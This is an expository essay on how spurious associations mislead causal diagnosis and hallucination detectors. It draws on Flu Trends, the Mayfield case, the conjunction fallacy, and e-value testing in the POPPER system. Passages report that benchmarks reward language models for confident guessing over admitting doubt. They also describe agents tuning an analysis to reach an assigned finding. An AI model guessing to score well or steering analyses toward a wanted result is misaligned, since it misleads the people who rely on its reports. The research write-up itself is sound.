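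Benjamini and Hochberg recommend this approach for screening, for example when chemists look for promising drugs among many chemicals and too many false leads would burden the next stage of testing. The engineers' task is similar. However, the guarantee in *False Discovery Rate Control* requires the p-values of the ineffective candidates to be independent of each other. If thirty of the assistant's candidates all depend on the number of visitors, one busy afternoon could make all thirty pass together. The procedure also requires knowing m, which is impossible when an assistant gives a single cause, because it has in effect chosen that cause from a great many possible ones that nobody can count.

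### Reusing the data that suggested a hypothesis

An activity with no effect on the servers, like the shop's newsletter, can fall on every slowdown day by chance. If the records cover ten slowdowns and 1,000 such activities, each on its own random half of all days, about one activity, perhaps the canteen serving soup, will have happened on all ten slowdown days.

Testing the soup theory on those same ten days adds no evidence. The engineers picked soup because it had a perfect score on those days, so it was certain to get a perfect score in the test, with a p-value of about 0.001, whether or not soup matters. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1. The canteen will probably have served soup at about five of the next ten slowdowns.

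The original ten days can still serve as evidence if the engineers account for the whole search. With 1,000 tests, the Bonferroni limit is 0.00005, and the p-value for soup is far above it. If they don't know how many possibilities they searched, they need data that the search didn't use. They can wait for more slowdowns, or set some of the old ones aside before the search begins and use them only for the final test. The data they set aside must still resemble the situations in which they want to use the result, which is easy to overlook.

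### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity in the United States from Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes official weekly figures for the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but they arrive one or two weeks late.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) built the model in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* by comparing each of 50 million common search queries with the CDC figures in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. They had 128 weeks of data for each region, or 1,152 data points altogether. They then ranked the queries by how well each one predicted weeks not used for fitting, and kept the top 45.

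Even 1,152 overstates the amount of evidence, because the weeks came from four flu seasons and all nine regions have winter at the same time. Some of the 50 million queries were bound to follow the same winter curve for other reasons, much as Yule's smooth waves did. Among the next 55 queries on the list, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including searches about high school basketball and, at number 81, "oscar nominations".

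Ginsberg and colleagues took sensible precautions. They deliberately did not remove unrelated queries in advance, because the method would have been shown to be invalid if those queries had filled the top of the list. All 45 queries they kept concerned flu, its remedies, its complications or related illnesses. They also tested the model on 42 later weeks they had set aside, the kind of test the soup theory would have failed. The model's estimates for those weeks had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures.

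In the spring of 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, reports that the correlation fell from 0.91 over the previous years to 0.29 in the first wave, which lasted from late March to the start of August. The correlation recovered in the second wave, but the estimates were far too low.

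The model's queries help to explain this. About 48% of its search volume was for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or their symptoms, and only 8% was for the symptoms of flu itself. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the CDC figures closely, while searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below what the model expected. Cook and colleagues could not determine exactly why. People may search differently in summer, and the CDC figures may also have shifted because people with mild symptoms were more likely to see a doctor in the first weeks.

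Ginsberg and colleagues could not have found the weakness by testing on the 42 weeks they set aside, because those weeks covered another ordinary flu season. Reading the list of queries could not have exposed it either, because pneumonia is obviously connected with flu.

Google introduced a new version of Flu Trends in September 2009, with about 160 queries. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures in the first wave, but Google had used data from those weeks to build it. The second wave is a better test because most of it came later, and the correlation there was 0.99. But between August 2011 and September 2013, Flu Trends overestimated flu activity in 100 of 108 weeks, at one point by more than a factor of two. Changes to Google's search page may have contributed, such as suggesting further searches to people who typed in a symptom. A simple projection from CDC figures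 that were already weeks old had smaller errors, so a high correlation with the official figures was not enough to show that the searches added anything to them.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI concluded that it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2006) investigated the mistake and reported its findings in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*.

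According to the review's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, the FBI's computer searched the prints of more than 47 million people and returned 20 candidates ranked by similarity, with Mayfield fourth. An examiner decided that his print matched and, as was normal practice, did not compare the rest of the list.

Like the similarity search in the shop's assistant, the fingerprint program returns the closest items it has, even if the right one is not among them. According to the Office of the Inspector General, the FBI databases held over 470 million individual fingerprints. Suppose a finger from the wrong person looks this similar once in 100 million comparisons (the figure is invented). If detectives already have a suspect who is innocent and compare all ten fingers, they will find such a false match in about one in 10 million cases. A search of 470 million prints will produce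 4.7 false matches on average. The same similarity is therefore much weaker evidence when it comes from a database search.

A fingerprint examiner with 14 years on a certification board told the Office of the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications, and that all but one involved candidates from computer searches. This fits the arithmetic, but comparing error rates would also require knowing how many correct identifications came from searches.

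Mayfield's fingerprint did resemble the one from Madrid. The FBI examiner charted 15 details that the two seemed to share, such as places where a ridge ends or divides. Ten of them also matched, in position and in the number of ridges between them, details on the finger of Ouhnane Daoud, the Algerian man who had left the Madrid print. The other five, which lay in blurred or ambiguous parts of that print, had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The office concluded that the examiner had read them into the print after seeing them in Mayfield's.

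The search records show that the examiner marked seven details for the computer before he had seen Mayfield's print, then changed the type or position of five of them, each time to fit Mayfield better. Four of those five had been right the first time. The examiners also relied on very fine details, such as pores, none of which matched Daoud. One examiner found a pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", but the dots did not appear in another impression of Mayfield's finger taken the same day.

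The error also passed the FBI's other filters. Under one rule, a single difference that an examiner cannot explain rules out an identification. The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's, but the examiners attributed it to a separate touch of the finger. The office found too little evidence for this explanation. The rule could not stop an identification if examiners could accept any explanation for a difference.

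A second examiner, who had 35 years of experience, confirmed the match. A unit chief and, later, a court-appointed expert agreed. An outside panel thought that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had influenced the FBI's two later examiners. The Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that this caused the error. But even examiners who didn't know each other's conclusions would have been comparing the same two unusually similar prints, so their mistakes would not have been independent.

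The Spanish police provided a more independent check, and on 13 April they reported that their own comparison was negative. According to the Office of the Inspector General, the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" before it had found out why the Spanish disagreed. FBI agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and he spent two weeks in detention before the Spanish police identified Daoud. Among other changes, the office recommended that examiners write down what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's.

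The examiners did not know Mayfield's name or religion when they first made the match. Investigators then learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The office concluded that these facts probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to catch its error but were not the main reason for it. His religion and legal work made the story of his guilt more complete but provided no information about the ridges on his finger.

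### When detail makes a story more convincing

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied how a fuller story can seem more probable when it cannot be. For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because every case in which both are true is also a case in which A is true. Breaking this rule is known as the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. When they asked 88 students how closely she resembled the typical member of various groups, 85% ranked "active in the feminist movement" first, "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" second and "bank teller" third. This order is reasonable because adding feminism makes the description fit Linda better. But most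 people gave the same order when asked about probability. In a version with only the two bank teller statements, 85% of respondents chose the longer one as more probable, according to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011).

Tversky and Kahneman also gave the two statements to different people, and the longer statement still received the higher average rank, even among doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory. Using separate groups rules out the possibility that people rank the longer statement higher because they see both and take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on GreaterWrong, makes the same point about a forecasting experiment in which each group saw only one version of a possible future event. However, a longer version may also remind forecasters of a way the event could happen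 that they had not considered.

Ease of recall has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words on four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and asked others how many seven-letter words would have "n" as their sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second, but the median estimates were 13.4 for the first and 4.7 for the second.

Suppose there is a 20% probability that the release caused the shop's slowdown. A longer explanation is that the release changed a database query, the query locked the orders table, and the lock held up the checkout page. If the release is at fault, say there is a 50% chance that it caused the slowdown through a changed query, and if so, a 50% chance that the query locked the table. The longer explanation then has a probability of at most 5%, although it sounds much more like it came from someone who has found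 the fault. Real incident reports contain such detail, so a language model trained on them will readily include it, whether or not anyone has looked at the database.

The detail is still useful because it gives the engineers something to check. A locked table should leave a trace in the database's records. Finding one would give them a good reason to take the explanation more seriously, which its plausibility alone did not.

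### When plausibility is evidence

The engineers still have reason to consider plausibility. Tversky and Kahneman themselves observe that what seems typical also tends to be common. A typical summer day is warm and sunny because most summer days are. Somebody who knows a subject well has learned many such regularities, so an explanation that seems implausible to them often conflicts with something they know.

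Suppose an engineer who understands the shop's systems reads the 1,000 candidates and finds 90% of the true ones plausible, but only 20% of the false ones. This leaves 9 true candidates and 198 false ones. If the original test works as well on these as before, 7.2 true and 9.9 false candidates will pass, so 42% of the survivors will be true, compared with 14% without the engineer. A quick reading by a knowledgeable person can therefore help a lot, even though it would be a poor test by itself.

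Using prior knowledge to filter candidates will sometimes remove a true one. Physicists who bet against parity violation, for example, were wrong. The filter also works only where the knowledge is relevant. It is obvious that basketball does not cause flu, but the weakness of pneumonia searches as a guide to flu became clear only after a summer pandemic.

The engineer's judgement helps because it draws on something other than the incident reports. If a second language model trained on the same reports replaces the engineer, it may rate nearly all the candidates as plausible, since they came from the patterns it learned. If it passes 95% of the true candidates and 95% of the false ones, the share of true candidates stays at 1%.

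## Can a system's own confidence reveal a spurious association?

If the shop's assistant was only guessing when it blamed the release, measuring its confidence may reveal that. The engineers could then drop the explanation without checking any servers. Filters based on a model's confidence are attractive because they need no outside evidence and can run on every answer.

### Ways to measure confidence

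The simplest filters look at how a language model spreads its probability over the possible next words. A standard measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

which is zero when a single word has all the probability. Suppose the assistant gives "release" 70%, "disk" 20% and "traffic" 10%. The entropy is 0.80, using natural logarithms. If it gives "release" 98% and the other two 1% each, the entropy is only 0.11. A related measure, perplexity, is low when the model gave high probabilities to the words it wrote. Both should catch errors that a model makes when several continuations were almost equally likely. But entropy also rises when the model wavers between "release" and "deployment", which here mean the same thing.

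Semantic entropy avoids this problem. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar described it in 2023, and a paper in *Nature* followed in 2024. To measure it, one asks the model the same question several times with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and applies the entropy formula to the groups. In an example from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), four of five answers agree, and the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all five agree, it is zero. A simpler version, self-consistency, is the share of answers that match the most common one.

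Both are meant to catch invented details that change from one answer to the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A user can also ask a model to state its confidence, or ask it whether its answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to the word "True". Both methods suit errors that the model can detect when it checks its answer. The first method works even when the provider doesn't disclose word probabilities.

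A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each word, to predict whether an answer is right. Researchers train it on the hidden states from answers they know to be right or wrong. They hope to catch errors that show up in the hidden states even when the text sounds certain.

A common score for these filters is AUROC, the probability that the filter rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect filter scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

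### The surname experiment

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people to test how these filters handle associations. Each person had a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and an employer's city. The researchers linked surnames to particular attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. A person had the linked attribute with probability ρ and a random one otherwise.

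Wang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on texts about 10,000 of these people, with each person described in 50 different ways. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about 5,000 of them. They also taught SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about invented people. Finally, they asked the models for the birthplaces of people who appeared in the training data and people who did not. For the small models, they created the unknown people by changing the middle names of known ones. Any answer about an unknown person counted as a hallucination, which the filters had to detect.

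Some filters did this well when ρ was zero, but their scores fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were of little use at 0.9. The scores fell for perplexity, two forms of entropy, a measure based on the model's attention (the mechanism that passes information between words) and probes. The larger SmolLM2 showed the same decline.

Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. If ρ is zero, a surname gives no information about where an unknown person was born, and a model that has learned this assigns each city a probability of 1%, for an entropy of 4.6 nats. If ρ is 0.9, the city associated with the surname gets about 90%, and the entropy falls to about 0.8 nats. The model has still learned nothing about this particular person, but its output now looks much more like recall.

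In another version, Wang and colleagues linked a particular phrasing of the question, rather than a name, to an attribute. Perplexity's score was close to 1 without the link and fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

They also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known ones. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from models answering "I don't know" about people in their training data. Simply making the models more cautious would not have helped, because they already refused too many questions about known people.

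The word "hallucination" needs care here. With ρ at 0.9, a guess based on the surname would be right for about nine in ten new people from the same population, so 90% confidence is reasonable as a forecast. The filters failed to separate recalled answers from inferred ones, which is different from failing to detect false answers.

The tenth person, who breaks the pattern, still gets the same confident answer as the other nine, so no confidence threshold can single out the error. And if somebody uses the model where surnames predict nothing, its confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy falls to about 1%. The shop's assistant is overconfident in the same way, because its incident reports exaggerate how often a failure follows a release.

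Pesaranghader and Li acknowledge that entropy fails to detect errors a model repeats confidently, and suggest measuring calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. To do this, one groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. This can show that a model is overconfident in general, but it requires already-checked answers. Also, a model that is 90% confident in every answer and 90% accurate gets a perfect result, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

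### Questions with real answers

Wang and colleagues next turned to SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and to four larger models: GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Nobody knows ρ for real text, so they used Wikipedia as a stand-in. They ran each question ten times, took the most common answer, and compared the articles that mention things named in the question with the articles that mention things named in the answer. Their measure was

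J = articles mentioning both / articles mentioning either.

When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. J between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer is 0.0785, about eight times its value for the correct one (0.0099).

In general, as J rose, the models' stated confidence increased and their ten answers agreed more often. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3, Wang and colleagues also tested filters based on word probabilities and hidden states. These filters became steadily worse as J rose, and most did little better than chance in the group of questions with the highest J values. The researchers tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 only on stated confidence and self-consistency, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe inside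 GPT-5 would have done better.

J is an imperfect substitute for ρ. Paris and France appear together because Paris is in France, so a high J can reflect a sound association as easily as a spurious one. A good model should be more confident about such answers. The decline in the filters' performance is better evidence, because they have to separate right answers from wrong ones within each group. But questions with a high J may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are.

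Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, came closer to isolating associations in real facts. In their example, a model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together. The same link gives the right answer when the question is where he studied. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of real people, 12,293 questions in all, then blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. They classed a wrong answer as an association error if the blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. Llama made 1,406 association errors and 7,381 other errors.

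The table gives the AUROC of three filters on Llama's answers.

| Filter | Association errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probe at the last word of the question | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The objection about invented people doesn't apply here, because these people exist and the answers are false. Sorting the errors by how much they depend on the name accounts for some of their resemblance to correct answers, but Cheang and colleagues also found this resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the model.

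Llama was also trained to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on other kinds of errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to those errors, but only 28% of questions that led to association errors. This was close to the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on association errors themselves raised the refusal rate for them to only 33%.

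Association errors appeared in 14% of answers about the most popular group of people and 1% of answers about the least popular. A model has more associations with famous people that can lead to errors, even though fame is often a reason to trust its answers.

### Why asking again doesn't help

Asking the assistant again can return the same error, so it exposes only errors that vary from one answer to the next.

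If each answer independently has a probability p of naming the release, all ten will name it with probability p¹⁰. For p = 0.5 this is about one in a thousand, so asking ten times will almost certainly reveal the model's uncertainty. For p = 0.99 it is about 90%, whether or not the release is the cause.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 random samples. They compared nine models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many repeated errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones. The lower scores follow almost by definition, because an error that never varies has no entropy. Probes also did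 worse on repeated errors, which is more surprising because they don't depend on repeated sampling. Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes repeated errors. Spurious associations are a plausible cause, but widespread misconceptions in the training text could have the same effect.

### The kernel-regression argument

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect the problem in any model that learns general patterns. Their argument uses kernel regression, which predicts a point's label mainly from the labels of similar points.

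Each point stands for a fact and has the label +1 or −1. In one region, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time, so the average label there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, or −0.98 where the prediction is −1. In another region, the labels are set by coin toss, so their average is zero and a model can only memorise them one by one. The model's confidence is the size of its output, and the filter drops every answer whose confidence is below a threshold τ. Ideally, the filter would keep the answers for the training points and drop all the others.

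With ordinary smoothing and enough data, the output approaches the average label everywhere. Confidence is then high for unseen points in the first region and low for training points in the second. With an extremely narrow kernel, the model memorises every training point and outputs zero everywhere else, so the filter works perfectly but the model cannot generalise to new points.

Some models fit every training point and also predict new ones well. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a model's output still approaches 0.98 in size at unseen points in the first region. Any τ below 0.98 will therefore let those answers through.

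The theorem also holds for very wide neural networks under idealised conditions, but it is not yet known whether it describes a working language model. As in the surname experiment, most confident answers at unseen points are correct. The theorem shows that confidence can't distinguish memory from inference, and an inference becomes dangerous when the pattern behind it stops holding.

### Why training and grading reward guessing

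Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to a different source. They start with the base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and argue that it would produce some errors even if its training text contained none.

Their proof compares writing with a quiz. Half of the quiz statements come from the training text and are valid, and the other half are random picks from all plausible errors. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

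error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text. Ordinary training keeps this gap small, because otherwise the model could predict better just by rescaling its probabilities.

The proof of the inequality bounds two kinds of quiz error separately. Twice the quiz error is the share of errors the model accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model writes one of them. The share of valid text rejected is, to within δ, at most the total probability the model gives to rejected statements. At most |V|/|E| of that total falls on valid statements, since each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|,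 and the rest falls on errors. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern and every person has 364 wrong ones. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, so it will also make errors when it writes the date. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If that share is 20% for birthdays, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

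A base model could learn to abstain in later training, but most tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing a birthday at random scores better on average than abstaining, because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their ratings also discourages abstaining.

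Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, 0.75 makes it 3 (they print 2, but their formula gives 3), and 0.9 makes it 9. They want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few specialised hallucination tests would carry little weight against all the others that reward guessing.

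### Would better incentives cure association errors?

The rule makes it worthwhile for a model to admit doubt, but a strong association can leave the model with little doubt even when it is wrong. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident that the release is at fault, but such answers are right only 20% of the time. With a target of 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. The assistant answers because, at 90% confidence, it expects to gain 0.6 points on average, but it actually loses an average of 2.2 points per answer.

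A model that keeps losing points for confident wrong answers could learn to lower its confidence, but only if the grader knows the true causes and the questions include enough cases where the spurious association fails. If the grader relies on old incident reports that contain the same association, it will reward the model for repeating the mistake.

The refusal experiments are the closest evidence available, and their results are discouraging but not conclusive. Fairly small models were trained to copy "I don't know" from examples, which is different from rewarding a large model for choosing well when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues also don't present their rule as a fix for all errors. They treat false statements in the training text, and questions unlike those seen in training, as separate sources of error.

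There is also evidence that models can estimate their own uncertainty to a useful degree. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This is compatible with the failures on associations, because a model can be well calibrated over a whole test and still be confidently wrong on a group of questions within it.

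A newer detector, described in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025), has a model check a statement step by step in writing, then reads the hidden states of that check instead of those of the statement. This might help with the question about Adve if the model learned of her election and recalls it while reasoning. It seems less likely to help when the model never learned the fact, because the check would then rely on the same association. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) tried to identify different types of hallucination from hidden states. It found a stable trace of one type in 19 of 20 runs, but its classifier failed to tell the types apart. The model was the smallest version of GPT-2, so the results are only weak evidence about larger models.

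Tan and colleagues had more success by adding a second model. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample. They therefore also fed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on its hidden states, and combined the two probes' results. When they trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other, scores on repeated errors rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes, so the shop would do best with a second model that had never learned from the shop's incident reports.

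## What does it take to dismiss a candidate on evidence?

When the engineers at the web shop found that the servers without the 13:55 release were as slow as the others, the probability that the release was at fault fell from 43% to 7%. They could count this result against the release for three reasons. The release explanation predicted that the servers without it would be faster, and the rival explanations did not. The assistant had not used the observation when it suggested the release. And we assume the engineers had decided beforehand which result would make them drop the explanation.

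### Conditions for a fair test

If the release slowed the shop, servers that never received the update should still be fast. If a rush of customers slowed the shop, those servers should be slow too. Measuring only the updated servers would not have helped the engineers choose between the two explanations, because those servers would be slow in either case.

Language models also struggle to choose tests that could prove a guess wrong. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 of them on games in which the player has to discover a hidden rule. Suppose the true rule is "all servers are slow" and the player guesses "updated servers are slow". Every updated server will fit the guess, so only a server without the update can show that the guess is too narrow. Models trained to reason before answering generally did better than models trained only to follow instructions, but no model came close to optimal play.

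The observation must also be independent of whatever suggested the candidate, so the original ten slowdown days could not test the soup theory. The response times of the untouched servers could count, even if they were already in the logs when the assistant answered, provided it had not used them. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a test that uses two independent parts of a dataset, the first to choose a hypothesis and the second to test it. Even a careless choice does not raise the rate of false acceptances.

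Finally, the engineers need to write down what result would make them dismiss the release as a candidate, such as the untouched servers taking more than 1.5 times as long as usual to respond between 14:00 and 14:10. Otherwise, engineers can always find a reason to discount the result if they suspect the release, or to stress it if they wrote the release.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, showed how much results can vary when no rule fixes the analysis in advance. They gave two AI agents the same American health survey. One agent had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no correlation. Both could choose whom to include and which other factors to adjust for, as long as their choices were defensible. The first agent reported a p-value of 0.0006 and the second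 reported 0.855. This small demonstration had only one result per agent, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A plan that fixed the sample and the adjustments in advance would have stopped at least one agent from getting its result.

### Refuted, unsupported and untested

The two results conflict less than their p-values suggest, though Fa and Culjak describe them as conflicting. The first agent estimated that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D goes with a depression score 0.045 points lower. The second estimated a score 0.005 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis didn't rule out the effect, even though it failed to find it.

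A candidate is refuted when the observations are much less probable if it is true than if it is false. It is unsupported when somebody has tested it and the result does not favour it. It is untested when nobody has made an observation that could distinguish it from rival explanations.

Whether a negative result refutes a candidate or leaves it merely unsupported depends largely on the test's power, the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Suppose the engineers compare two updated servers with two untouched ones, using a test with a 5% rate of false acceptances. Response times vary so much that the test has a power of only 20%. If it finds no difference, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and the probability that the release is the cause falls from 20% to 17%. With enough servers to give a power of 99%, the same finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.95, and the probability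 falls from 20% to about 0.3%. The engineers could report "We found no significant difference" after either test, but only the larger test refutes the release as the cause.

### Explaining away

The engineers may also lose interest in the release because they have found another cause. Suppose each afternoon has a 10% chance of a faulty release and an independent 10% chance of a failing disk. Either one always slows the shop, and nothing else does. The shop is then slow on 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of afternoons, and on a slow afternoon the probability of a faulty release is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%.

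Now an engineer finds a failing disk. The disk would have slowed the shop whether or not the release was faulty, so the slowdown is no longer evidence about the release, and the probability that the release is faulty drops back to 10%. Statisticians call this "explaining away".

The faulty disk removes the slowdown as evidence against the release, but it doesn't show that the release is sound. In one out of ten such cases, both are causes. The engineers then replace the disk and the shop stays slow, but they have already ruled out the release.

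Confirming one cause can even make another more probable, if the two reinforce each other. Suppose a sale brings in extra customers and a faulty release makes the servers do more work to produce each page. The table gives the probability of a slowdown in each case.

| | No sale | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sound release | 5% | 10% |
| Faulty release | 10% | 90% |

If sales and faulty releases are independent and each has a 10% probability, then knowing only that the shop slowed down makes the probability of a faulty release 27%. Learning that there was also a sale raises it to 50%, because a sale by itself rarely slows the shop.

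An archive of incident reports can hide all this. In the disk example, every slow afternoon without a failing disk had a faulty release, but only 10% of slow afternoons with a failing disk had one. An assistant that learns only from slow afternoons will find that the two causes tend not to occur together, although they are unrelated. It will then be too quick to rule out one when it finds the other.

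### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of language models that designs and runs tests of hypotheses. It is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that tests can refute scientific hypotheses but never prove them.

A user gives POPPER a hypothesis, for example that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. POPPER then tries to refute the null hypothesis that the gene has no such effect. A successful falsification therefore counts in favour of the user's hypothesis.

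A design agent first derives a testable prediction, such as that ZAP70 and the genes of the interleukin-2 pathway are active in the same tissues. It has access to the database's structure but not its data, so it can't choose a test based on the results. A second language model checks the test's relevance by scoring how strongly the null hypothesis implies that the test will find nothing, and POPPER discards tests with low scores. An execution agent then writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.

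Huang and colleagues prove that POPPER limits false acceptances under assumptions that resemble the conditions for testing the release. If the user's hypothesis is false, there must be no effect for any of the tests to find. Each test must be valid given the data already used, and the agents must have been trained independently of the data. The decision to stop may depend only on data already used. Independent training is hard to guarantee with public databases, since a language model may have learned from papers that analysed them.

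### From p-values to a running score

POPPER combines its tests by turning each p-value into an e-value, which Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, define as the value of a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One can think of it as the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, such bets make no profit on average, so a large payout is a reason to doubt it.

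The conversion is

e = κ × p^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this becomes e = 0.5/√p. In the standard case, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so the average e-value is

∫₀¹ 0.5/√p dp = 1,

as the definition requires. POPPER multiplies the e-values and rejects the null hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false acceptance rate one is willing to tolerate. For a rate of 5% the threshold is 20. Three moderately small p-values are enough to pass it:

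| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 28.0 |

A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

The published example for ZAP70 fits κ = 0.5, except for the final product. The first test had a p-value of 1.0, which gave a product of 0.5, and the second had 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third test failed and gave no result. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which should raise the product to about 61, but Huang and colleagues report 30.78. Their figure would fit if the failed test had also halved the product, although they describe failed tests as only recorded. The discrepancy doesn't affect the outcome, because they used α = 10% and both figures are above the threshold of 10. Halving the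 product after a failed test can only make the procedure stricter.

POPPER can check the product after every test. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and a gambler starts with one dollar, stakes everything on each test in turn, and stops on reaching 20 dollars. Every bet is fair or worse, so the gambler can't end up with more than one dollar on average. If the probability of reaching 20 dollars were above 5%, the average would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 dollar, so the probability must be at most 5%, however many tests there are.

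This is Ville's inequality, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) confirms that it allows testing to stop as soon as the product reaches the threshold. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because each further test adds another chance of a false acceptance.

The freedom to stop weakens the guarantee. Fisher's combined test, an older method, would merge the three p-values in the table into a single p-value of 0.0014, while a product of 28 guarantees only 1/28, or about 0.036. But Fisher's method requires the tests to be independent and their number to be fixed in advance.

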